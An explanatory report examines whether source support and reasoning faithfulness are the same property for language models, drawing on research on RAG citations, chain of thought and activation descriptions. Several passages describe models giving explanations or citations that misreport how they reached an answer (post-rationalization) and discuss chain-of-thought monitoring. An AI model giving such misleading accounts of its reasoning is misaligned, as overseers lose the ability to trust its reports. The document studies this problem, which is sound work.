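# Whether faithfulness to sources and faithfulness to reasoning are the same property

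## Two meanings of the word "faithfulness"

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" in two senses when they study text written by language models. In text generation, which includes summarising, translating and answering questions from documents, a text is faithful when every claim in it follows from the source the model worked from. A doctor who asks a model to summarise a patient's record mostly needs this kind of faithfulness. In interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, an explanation is faithful when it accurately describes the process that produced the output. This is what a judge needs when asking why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend. To distinguish the two, this report calls the first *source support* and the second *reasoning faithfulness*.

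Both senses received influential definitions at the July 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), presented in the summarization track, addressed faithfulness to sources. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP) in the interpretability track, addressed faithfulness to reasoning. The conference website lists four papers as similar to Jacovi and Goldberg's. Two are about explanations, and two are about keeping summaries and descriptions of tables consistent with their sources.

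### Faithfulness to a source

A source can be a news article, a table or a set of passages from a search. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and one sentence often contains several. Maynez and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it had any stretch of words that the article did not support. They allowed paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the article.

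The technical name for this kind of support is entailment. In logic, one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The usual definition in practice is looser. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition run by the US standards agency, says that a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. Entailment need not hold in both directions. For example, "A Labour MP resigned" entails "an MP resigned", but not the other way round. Developers train natural language inference (NLI) models to detect entailment.

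Even the plainer of the two senses has an unclear boundary, because its definition assumes that the reader brings some background knowledge, and how much is a matter of judgement. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist's summary of it uses the words "President Obama". They class this as a hallucination, although a typical reader would make the inference without noticing.

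Hallucinations come in two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article in the BBC set reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and names Sadiq Khan as the likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which wrongly joins a name and an office from the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain. Another system's summary of the same article mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election", but the article never gives the year.

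A statement is faithful to a source if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world, so a true statement can still be unfaithful. In the BBC study, three annotators read each summary. All three marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, and in 73.1% to 79.3% of those written by the four 2020 systems. The journalists' sentences had originally opened the articles, so they often carried true details that the rest of the text left out. By contrast, over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations (details absent from the source) were false.

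An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is factually correct but contradicts the document, which supports the false answer "Mars".

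Usage has changed since 2020. In *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the sense of consistency with the input for tasks like summarization and translation. For open-ended tasks such as writing a news story, where the input cannot contain everything the output needs, they defined faithfulness as agreement with world knowledge, which is the same as factuality. Bang and colleagues redefined "extrinsic hallucination" as output inconsistent with the model's training data. By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training is wrong but does not hallucinate. The older meaning is more useful for questions about source support because applying it requires only the text and the source, not knowledge of the training data.

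### Retrieval and the usual score

Much of the present interest in source support comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages relevant to a question and a model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name and combined two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Non-parametric memory is the collection of documents, which people can inspect, correct or replace without retraining the model. A RAG answer can draw on both, and its wording may not show which one each claim came from.

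Developers usually have no reference answers to compare with, so they compare the answer with the passages. *Ragas* (2023), which introduced a widely used evaluation tool of the same name, proposed the score that has become standard. A language model splits the answer into a set of statements S. It then decides for each one whether someone could infer it from the passages. If V is the set of statements that pass, the score is

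F = |V| / |S|

that is, supported claims divided by all claims. The tool's documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, works through a short case. The retrieved passage describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born 14 March 1879. The answer puts Einstein's birth in Germany on 20 March 1879. This makes two claims, one about the place and one about the date. The passage supports the place and not the date, so the score is 1/2, or 0.5.

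In that case the failing claim is false. If the answer is instead "Einstein was born in Germany, in the city of Ulm", the second claim is true, but the passage doesn't mention Ulm, so the score is again 0.5. The score does not distinguish an error from a correct fact drawn from the model's parametric memory, and its designers did not intend it to. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software for language models, says that claims from the model's own knowledge count against the answer even when they are correct. The guide also calls the measure "groundedness".

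DeepEval, another evaluation package, doesn't follow the formula. It looks only for claims that contradict the passages, so the answer about Ulm would pass. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems given retrieved medical passages. A run with no passages scored 0.978, because an empty context leaves nothing to contradict. Absence of contradiction is therefore a weaker property than source support, since an answer can have it without any source.

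### Faithfulness to the model's reasoning

The second sense applies to explanations, which take several forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates three of them with one fact-checking example, in which a model has to compare a claim about the Rodney King riots with evidence. A highlight explanation scores each word of the input by its importance to the verdict and shows the reader the top ones, perhaps "Rodney", "California" and "USA". More elaborate versions link phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". A natural language explanation gives a reason in free prose, which may go beyond the words of the input.

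The third form is a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a standard example. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model writes that there are 8 golf balls and therefore 4 blue ones, then answers 4. Earlier models needed a prompt like "Let's think step by step" to write out their reasoning, while reasoning models do it unasked. A citation can also serve as an explanation if the reader takes it to mean that the model got the claim from the cited passage.

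A written reason and a chain of thought may look alike, but they can be produced in a different order. One common design for written reasons first draws the answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then draws a reason z from p(z | x, y). With a chain of thought, the model first draws the chain r from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, r), so the reasoning can influence the answer. As Sun notes, a coherent chain may still rationalise an answer instead of reflecting what led to it.

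Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They trace the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 work and list other names for roughly the same idea, including fidelity, accountability and descriptive accuracy. They mainly wanted to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that developers train on human-written explanations. The component learns to write what a person would have said, so its output will probably be plausible, but nothing makes it reflect the process that produced the prediction. They think this may be the worst case for the judge with the reoffending score, who would get a convincing account that misreports the model in a setting where the account has legal consequences.

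An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

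An explanation can also be correct without being faithful. Suppose that a model saw the juggler puzzle in training and simply recalled the answer, 4. The line about 8 golf balls would still be good arithmetic, but it would be wrong as an account of how the model got 4. The researcher Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, distinguishes a faithful explanation from a sound argument for the answer, which does not depend on any model's decision-making.

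This second definition is much less settled than the first. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) quotes an admission from the field that it is "only a loose description", but defends it as good enough to show what existing tests miss. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how one could compare two such processes. They also doubt that a strict yes or no makes sense, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore be inaccurate for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This is a different kind of degree from the 0.5 in the Einstein example, which comes from counting claims.

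### The question

Wang and colleagues distinguish faithfulness in traditional text generation, which is the extent to which the input supports the output, from reasoning faithfulness, which is whether an explanation accurately reflects the reasoning behind the prediction. They write that many researchers confuse the two, and cite a survey of hallucination that counts both departures from the user's input and a lack of self-consistency as failures of faithfulness. They call the survey's usage "input faithfulness". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) similarly counts drifting from the context, disobeying instructions and breaking logical consistency as failures of faithfulness.

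At least one of the studies that Wang and colleagues review has this problem. Its human graders labelled a case faithful when the answer and the written steps were both correct and logical, and unfaithful when the answer was correct but the steps were not. This measures the quality of the argument, so the model that recalled the 4 would be labelled faithful.

By definition, source support is a relation between two texts, while reasoning faithfulness is a relation between a text and the computation that led to an output. We can't tell from the definitions alone how the two properties behave in practice. A fair comparison needs a text to which both apply, such as the reason a RAG system gives for its verdict on a claim. We can check that reason against the retrieved passages and also ask whether it describes what the model did.

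If the two properties were identical, every such text would have both to the same degree. A weaker possibility is that one guarantees the other, so that full source support ensures reasoning faithfulness, or the reverse. A still weaker possibility is that neither guarantees the other, but they correlate reliably enough that a developer could measure whichever is easier to measure and predict the other. If they don't correlate either, the two properties share only a name.

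## The case that they are different properties

On this view, source support and reasoning faithfulness are separate properties, and a text can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg provided a basis for this view by distinguishing an explanation's accuracy about the model from its appeal to people, although they did not discuss sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to RAG in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that document. They observe that earlier work often conflated the two, and that some of it used "answer faithfulness" for what they call correctness.

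Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as a kind of self-explanation, which is an explanation that a model produces along with its answer. A chain of thought is another kind. They point to Merriam-Webster, which defines "attribute" as to explain by indicating a cause. On this reading, a "[1]" after a sentence implies both that document 1 supports the sentence and that the model got it from document 1. A reader can check the first by opening the document, but not the second, which is about what happened inside the system.

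In some systems the second claim is false because of how they are built. In one design, the system writes the answer first and then searches for passages that support it. In another, it retrieves documents before answering but finds its citations in a second, independent search. Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of citation unfaithful by design, even though the cited passages may fully support the claims. A developer could fairly reply that these citations are only there to help readers check the answer, but would then be valuing source support for its own sake, and so accepting that the two properties differ.

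### The substitution argument

We can write source support as S(t, D), where t is the text and D is the source. The Ragas score estimates S by counting the claims in t that D supports. Measuring reasoning faithfulness requires more information. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, write a measure of it as F(x, y, ε, M), where x is the input, y is the output, ε is the explanation and M is the model, including any instructions in its prompt. In a RAG system the model reads the retrieved passages, so D matters to both functions, but only F takes M as an argument.

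Suppose models A and B are asked for the capital of Germany and given document 1, which contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". Model A takes its answer from the document and cites it. Model B recalls the answer from training and cites the document because the two agree. Both models output "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]". S is the same for both because t and D are the same. F differs because the citation accurately reports where A's answer came from, but not where B's did. S and F are therefore different properties, and model B shows that full source support does not guarantee reasoning faithfulness. Even a perfect checker of source support couldn't distinguish the two cases, because it would compare the same two texts in both.

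The support score can also change when the way the model produced its answer does not. Model B answered from memory, and an evaluator can't change that later. But the answer's support score will be 1 if the evaluator compares it with an encyclopedia entry on Germany, and 0 if the evaluator compares it with a guide to Berlin's nightclubs.

Zaman and Srivastava use the same idea to build test cases. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they make two altered versions of a model, one in which Berlin is the capital and one in which London is. Both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons, and each one's explanation should be unfaithful to the other. In another task, the shared answer is correct. An ordinary model asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits should answer 2, and so should a model altered to class countertops as fruit and grapes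 as furniture.

These cases are slightly less clean than the thought experiment because, in their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava altered the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, so the two versions had different inputs. They also tried editing the parameters directly, which is closer to the case of A and B.

### Whether the same answers imply the same reasoning

One objection is that models A and B could not exist, because models that give the same output must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rely on a principle like this, which they named the Model Assumption. Under this assumption, two models make the same predictions if, and only if, they use the same reasoning process, so an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. They present the Model Assumption as something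 the literature assumes, and leave open whether it is true.

However, the assumption concerns all of a model's predictions:

M₁(x) = M₂(x) for every input x ⇔ M₁ and M₂ reason in the same way

The substitution argument only needs two models that agree on one input. If we change document 1 to name Bonn as the capital, model A will answer "Bonn" and model B will still answer "Berlin". Because their predictions differ, the Model Assumption itself implies that they reason differently.

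Agreement on one output is weak evidence of shared reasoning. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, note that a classifier compresses a complicated calculation into a few possible labels. With two labels, even random reasoning would produce the same prediction half the time. They were discussing one model and two similar inputs, but the point also applies to two models and one input. Chance agreement is less likely when the answer is a city, but models often agree because both are right. A model that reads the answer in a source and one that remembers it can both output "Berlin".

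*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a standard that takes this into account, under which a faithful explanation should make readers better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. An observer who trusts the citation would expect the answer to change if the document changed, which is correct for A but not for B.

The objection is harder to meet if the two models agree on every input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face (on a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1). Their version had 59 numbers. Each sum has one right answer, so any two networks that master the task agree on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yet Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms. Both of the main ones place the numbers on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles of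 the two inputs. The "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between them and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. For inputs a and b, each algorithm gives a candidate answer c a score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

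This is a counterexample to the Model Assumption if a prediction is just the final answer, but not if it includes the scores, because then the networks make different predictions.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two algorithms are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. (For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.) They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. On their view, whether two models reason alike depends on how abstractly we describe them.

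In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask that an explanation match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches the outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it matches both. But more than one explanation may match both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search through a tiny network trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The search tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the network.

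These findings make reasoning faithfulness hard to define exactly, but they do not make it more like source support, which stays the same however we describe the model. They matter less for citations than for arithmetic, because any description that treats models A and B as reasoning alike must leave out whether the document affected the answer, which is what the citation is meant to show.

### Four combinations

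The Berlin example comes from Wallat and colleagues. In their version, the model has two documents. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. They call it *post-rationalization* when a model produces an answer from memory and then finds a document to fit it. The table below adapts their example to show all four combinations. The answer is "Berlin" every time, so it is always true.

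| | The account of where the answer came from is accurate | The account is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the answer** | The model has document 1, takes "Berlin" from it and cites it. | The model has document 1 but answers from memory. It cites document 1 because the two agree. |
| **The source does not support the answer** | The model has only document 2. It answers from memory and writes that the answer comes from its training. | The model has only document 2. It answers from memory and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there. |

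The two cases in the top row produce identical text. Wallat and colleagues point out that this makes unfaithful citations hard to spot and conclude that an evaluator has to consider the process as well as the citation.

The bottom-left case shows that an accurate explanation does not guarantee source support. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) write in an earlier version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a faithful model that answers from memory should either cite itself or give no citation. A dashboard that measures source support would give this honest answer a score of 0.

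A citation can also fall into this category. Suppose the only passage a model is given says that Bonn is no longer Germany's capital. The passage prompts the model to recall Berlin, so it answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. The passage influenced the answer but doesn't name the new capital. Wallat and colleagues would not call this citation faithful, because their definition requires support as well as influence. The citation is still at least partly accurate as an account of the model's reasoning, although it leaves out the model's use of memory.

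### Accurate explanations of wrong answers

Jacovi and Goldberg insist that we should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. Explanations are often most useful for wrong predictions, since a developer needs to know what caused an error to fix it. When the altered model answers "No, because London is the capital of France", any atlas would contradict it, but the explanation correctly identifies the false claim that led to the answer. If reasoning faithfulness required support from a reliable source, no explanation of this error could be faithful, including the most informative one.

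An accurate explanation can also reflect badly on a model when its answer is right. Ju and colleagues trained a model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the options. The model kept its original choice in 64.0% of all cases, and in 68.4% of the cases it had first answered correctly. An accurate explanation of many of these answers would have to include how little the question mattered. An explanation that linked the question to the passage might be fully supported by the source and still misdescribe how the model chose its answer.

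*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), which presents a method for explaining hallucinations, may confuse the two properties in one of its examples. The prompt states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra, instructs the model to rely on this information, and asks whether the capital is named Canberra. The model answers "No". The accompanying comment rates the explanation low on faithfulness because it appeals to real-world geography instead of the prompt. But the model's answer contradicts the prompt, so real-world geography may well have produced it. If so, the answer lacks source support but the explanation is accurate, as in the bottom-left case of the table.

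### A convincing explanation in court

The difference matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who believes a convincing but inaccurate explanation of a reoffending score. The case is hypothetical, but they cite Kaur and colleagues (2019), who found that even experts tend to trust explanations too much.

Their warning is about plausibility, but it applies to source support too. Suppose the explanation cites two earlier convictions and a missed court date, all of which are in the case file. If the model actually based its score on the defendant's postcode, the explanation is still false as an account of the decision. The defence would spend its time disputing the convictions, and nobody would ask about the postcode. If a claim were unsupported, the defence could at least challenge it, but checking this explanation against the file might make matters worse by giving the judge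 more reason to trust it.

### Who thinks they are the same

Hardly anyone argues that the two properties are strictly identical. Writers who define "faithfulness" usually pick one sense or note that there are two. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as consistency with the provided source and treats it as the opposite of hallucination. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists both senses. Studies that conflate the two properties mostly do so by naming one and measuring the other.

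In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) study search agents, which alternate between writing out their reasoning, searching and reading the results. They distinguish the two senses of faithfulness in their literature review, and their work is partly motivated by the concern that a chain of thought may not reveal what caused an answer. But their measures of "reasoning faithfulness" compare blocks of text. They use a language model to assess whether the reasoning is grounded in the search results. To link the reasoning to the answer, they use an entailment model and check whether the answer's wording appears in the reasoning. When they rewarded an agent for grounding its reasoning in the results, its average grounding score rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven sets of questions.

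The substitution argument applies to these scores, because a different agent that printed the same blocks of text would get the same scores, whatever had caused its answers. The scores therefore measure source support, with each block serving as the source for the next. The improvement is still worth having, because reasoning that ignores the search results is a real fault, but it doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

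Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) mix the two senses when they define faithfulness in *LExT*, a framework for judging medical explanations. They describe faithful explanations as firmly rooted in their context, then discuss how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. One of their three tests generates questions from an explanation and asks the model whether the explanation answers them, which reveals little about how the model reached its decision. The other two are closer to testing faithfulness to reasoning, because they change the explanation or remove key words and look at how the model responds. Nearly all of the overall faithfulness scores they report equal the average of the scores from those two tests alone.

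The remaining dispute is whether one property implies or predicts the other. The table rules out implication in both directions, but it doesn't show how common each case is. If models rarely behaved like model B, a supported citation would usually be faithful, and the distinction would matter less to developers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the belief that cited documents influenced the text a critical assumption that nobody has verified. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. That is too many for one property to guarantee the other, but the two could still be usefully correlated. To establish a correlation, researchers would have to show that citations with source support are faithful more often than those without it.

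## The case that both belong to one family

The substitution argument shows that checking source support and checking reasoning faithfulness require different information, but the two properties could still be closely related. In both cases, an evaluator compares a claim with something outside it and judges whether the claim has the right relation to it. On the unifying view, these are versions of one test that differ in what the claim is compared with.

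Like "faithfulness", the word "attribution" is used in two senses. Researchers who study citations use it for finding a source that backs up an output, while researchers who study training data use it for finding the documents that led the model to produce the output. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call these corroborative and contributive attribution and fit both into one framework.

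### One structure with two kinds of evaluator

The framework needs a set of claims Z, a set of possible sources D, an evaluator v and a cutoff α. Each claim z is a stretch of the output, read together with the question. The evaluator takes a claim and a source s and returns a number for how well s serves as an attribution for z. The attributions are then all the pairs that reach the cutoff:

A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

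The formula leaves open what v measures. A corroborative evaluator compares content:

v_corr(z, s) = 1 if s corroborates z, and 0 otherwise

"Corroborates" can mean that s contains the same words as z, that z paraphrases s, or that s entails z. The usual source-support scores are based on checking entailment.

A contributive evaluator returns a number between 0 and 1 for how much s mattered to a particular model M. It compares M with a counterfactual model that had the same training data except for s. Existing methods mostly look at the change in loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the original output. Worledge and colleagues propose looking at the content of the new answer instead. If y′ is the counterfactual model's answer to the same question, then

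v_cont(z, s) = 1 if v_corr(z, y′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

So the contributive evaluator contains a corroborative one. Their example is a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" when asked for the moon's diameter. Suppose that without s the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers". That answer doesn't entail the original figure, so s contributed. If the model would instead have answered "3,475,000 meters", the original figure still follows, so s did not contribute. An evaluator that required the same words would count the change of units as a change of answer.

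This is good evidence that the two properties are related, because it builds a test of causal influence from a test of textual support and an intervention. But the inner test compares the claim with y′, not with s, so it doesn't use the content of s. A page about tides could count as contributive if removing it changed the answer. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing training data do flag sources with no relevance to the output. They also restate the substitution argument, observing that corroborative attributions would still apply if another model had produced the same text.

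Their contributive sources are training documents. In 2023 they knew of no working version of the content-based evaluator for language models. They discuss passages in the prompt, the case that matters for RAG, only in an appendix, where they suggest asking what the model would have answered without the source in the prompt.

That question is much easier to answer than one about retraining, but it can miss real influence. Model A, for example, read "Berlin" in document 1. Without the document, A might answer "Berlin" from memory, and the evaluator would return 0 even though A had used the document. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. If the relevant information in a cited document changes, they expect a faithful model either to answer differently or to reach the same answer another way, such as from other evidence or memory, though only a different answer would be visible in the text.

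### A definition that requires both

Wallat and colleagues go further than a shared framework and make source support part of the definition of a faithful citation. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if

- the document is among those the model retrieved,
- the document supports the statement, and
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

By this definition every faithful citation is also correct, so reasoning faithfulness, at least for citations, guarantees source support.

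Wallat and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's definition as a basis for their own, but Jacovi and Goldberg's does not require the cited passage to support the statement. The two definitions therefore differ on a passage that the model used but that does not contain the statement, such as the one about Bonn no longer being the capital. Citing such a passage can be valuable. For example, the error in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" probably came from the BBC article, so a developer tracing the mistake would want a citation to that article, although it would not meet Wallat and colleagues' definition.

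A defender of the definition could reply that this depends on what a citation means. The citation to the BBC article is accurate if it means "this passage influenced the sentence", but inaccurate if it means "the model wrote this because the passage supports it", since the passage doesn't support it. On the stronger reading, which seems fair for most citations, support is part of accuracy rather than an extra requirement. This does not extend to explanations in general, because "the model confused two people in the article" could accurately explain a claim that no source supports. For reasoning traces, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats faithfulness and validity as separate goals.

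*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful reasoning step. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, must encode the content of the step, and this encoding must contribute causally to the output. Wallat and colleagues' definition places similar conditions on the retrieved passage, which must contain the relevant content and have helped to produce the output.

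Their experiments show why the two conditions need separate evidence. They gave DeepSeek-14B 200 tasks about security flaws in code, then recorded its activations while it reread its own reasoning. Simple classifiers could detect from the activations whether the reasoning included a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. Their AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was between 0.84 and 0.98. However, classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the activations may have encoded the step merely because the model had just read it.

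To test for causal influence, Li, Ma and colleagues neutralised the direction in the activations that corresponded to identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while neutralising random directions changed it in 5 to 11. The result is modest evidence of influence, which the match in content could not provide.

### Context faithfulness

Some tests compare only texts and still reveal something about what caused a model's answer. They measure context faithfulness, how well a model keeps to its prompt when the prompt contradicts its memory or lacks the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) uses documents that are factual, fictitious or partly altered. The model must use only the document and answer "Cannot be determined" if the document doesn't settle the question.

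FaithEval (Ming et al., 2024) includes other difficulties. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in large models, describes 2,400 questions whose passages lack a necessary detail and 1,500 with documents that contradict each other. In one example, the question is whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the passage gives carpooling figures only for 2015, so the faithful answer is "unknown". When documents conflict, the model should report the conflict instead of choosing one document's answer.

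The scoring needs only the text of the answer. An answer that the document supports is evidence that the model depended on the document when the document and the model's memory conflict, but not when they agree. This is why changing document 1 to name Bonn separated model A from model B.

Context faithfulness is therefore an intermediate property, but it concerns the model's answer, not its explanation of that answer. MemoReason's instructions even forbid the model to explain its reasoning. A model could base every answer on the fictitious documents and still say, when asked, that it used its general knowledge. How a model behaves when the passage contradicts its memory also doesn't show whether it relies on the passage when the two agree.

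A model may also follow a document more from ignorance of the fact than from deference to the text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) checked for this by testing whether models could recall the facts without any conflicting text, using 2,146 prompts per model. Small models could produce almost none of the answers in some categories, such as who wrote a book. Every model scored at least 50% in every category when choosing between the right name and a random one, but guessing would also score about 50%. If a model only faintly remembers a fact, its willingness to follow a document that contradicts it is weak evidence of how it would treat a fact it knows well.

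*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) applies the same logic to whole texts. The researchers gave models true, counterfactual and fictional data based on Czech and Slovak local knowledge, and had other models judge the resulting texts. When Kimi K3 was the judge, texts based on counterfactual data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true data. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge, the gap was three to four times as large. Models are less likely to have memorised local facts, so the conflict between the data and what a model has memorised may be stronger for famous facts.

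As in the moon example, the estimate of influence here comes from comparing textual scores before and after an intervention. This connects the two properties, but any error in the judge's assessment of source support carries over into the estimate.

### The model as its own source

A more ambitious way to unify the two is to treat an explanation as a text whose source is the model itself. Let C be a complete and accurate description of what model M did with an input. An explanation ε would then be faithful to the extent that C supports it:

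F(x, y, ε, M) = S(ε, C)

If we had C, a written account of the model's reasoning, reasoning faithfulness would be source support with C as the source. But nobody has C. Whoever wrote it would have to settle the same disputes about what counts as the model's reasoning, such as whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two.

Another problem is that S penalises unsupported claims but not omissions. Suppose a reoffending score depended slightly on two convictions and heavily on a postcode. An explanation that mentioned only the convictions, and called them a factor, would have full support from C but would still mislead the judge. Unlike support for a claim, an account of causes has to be reasonably complete. Worledge and colleagues find a similar difference in their survey of uses. One good source can be enough for question answering or fact-checking, but paying authors for their influence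 on an output and detecting bias in a model both require every relevant source.

### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Both properties apply to summaries of a model's reasoning. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning text by default and offers developers a summary. According to Anthropic's developer page *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary.

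A summary of a model's chain of thought has a source in the ordinary sense, the raw chain of thought, and readers may also take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. If the chain of thought supports the summary and is itself accurate about the computation, then whatever the summary states about the computation is accurate too. Faithfulness to the source therefore helps make the summary faithful to the reasoning, but it isn't enough on its own, because a summary can accurately report a chain of thought that is itself a rationalisation.

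Li, Ma and colleagues rank summaries of a chain of thought third in closeness to the model's computation, after the activations and the raw chain of thought and before the explanation in a user interface. They argue that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A checker that tests whether the source supports each claim in the summary should catch an invented step but could easily miss an omitted doubt. Their experiments used only activations and raw chains of thought, so they did not test these claims.

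Other summaries do affect the answer, because a model writes them to condense its long reasoning and then continues from them. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) evaluates such summaries on 512 stretches of reasoning per setting. It measures how many items from the original each summary keeps, and how many of the summary's items are absent from the original or conflict with it. Separately, it measures how closely the model's next steps resemble those it would have taken from the full text. A summary could agree closely with the original and still lead to different next steps if it left out the one item the model needed next.

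### Descriptions of activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) treat the model almost literally as a source. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic explains that researchers can't directly check a description's accuracy, so they reward descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The trained NLAs recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

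Some claims in the descriptions are about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check them against. Others are about the model's thinking, and there is no record to check those against. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a historical source the text did not mention. Deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their results on invented details do not cover claims about the model's thinking.

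A description can be faithful to a model's reasoning without being faithful to the source text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt gave little support for this, so a checker that compared the descriptions with the prompt would have marked the claim down. Yet it held up as a claim about the model, and it was the most useful one in the descriptions. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

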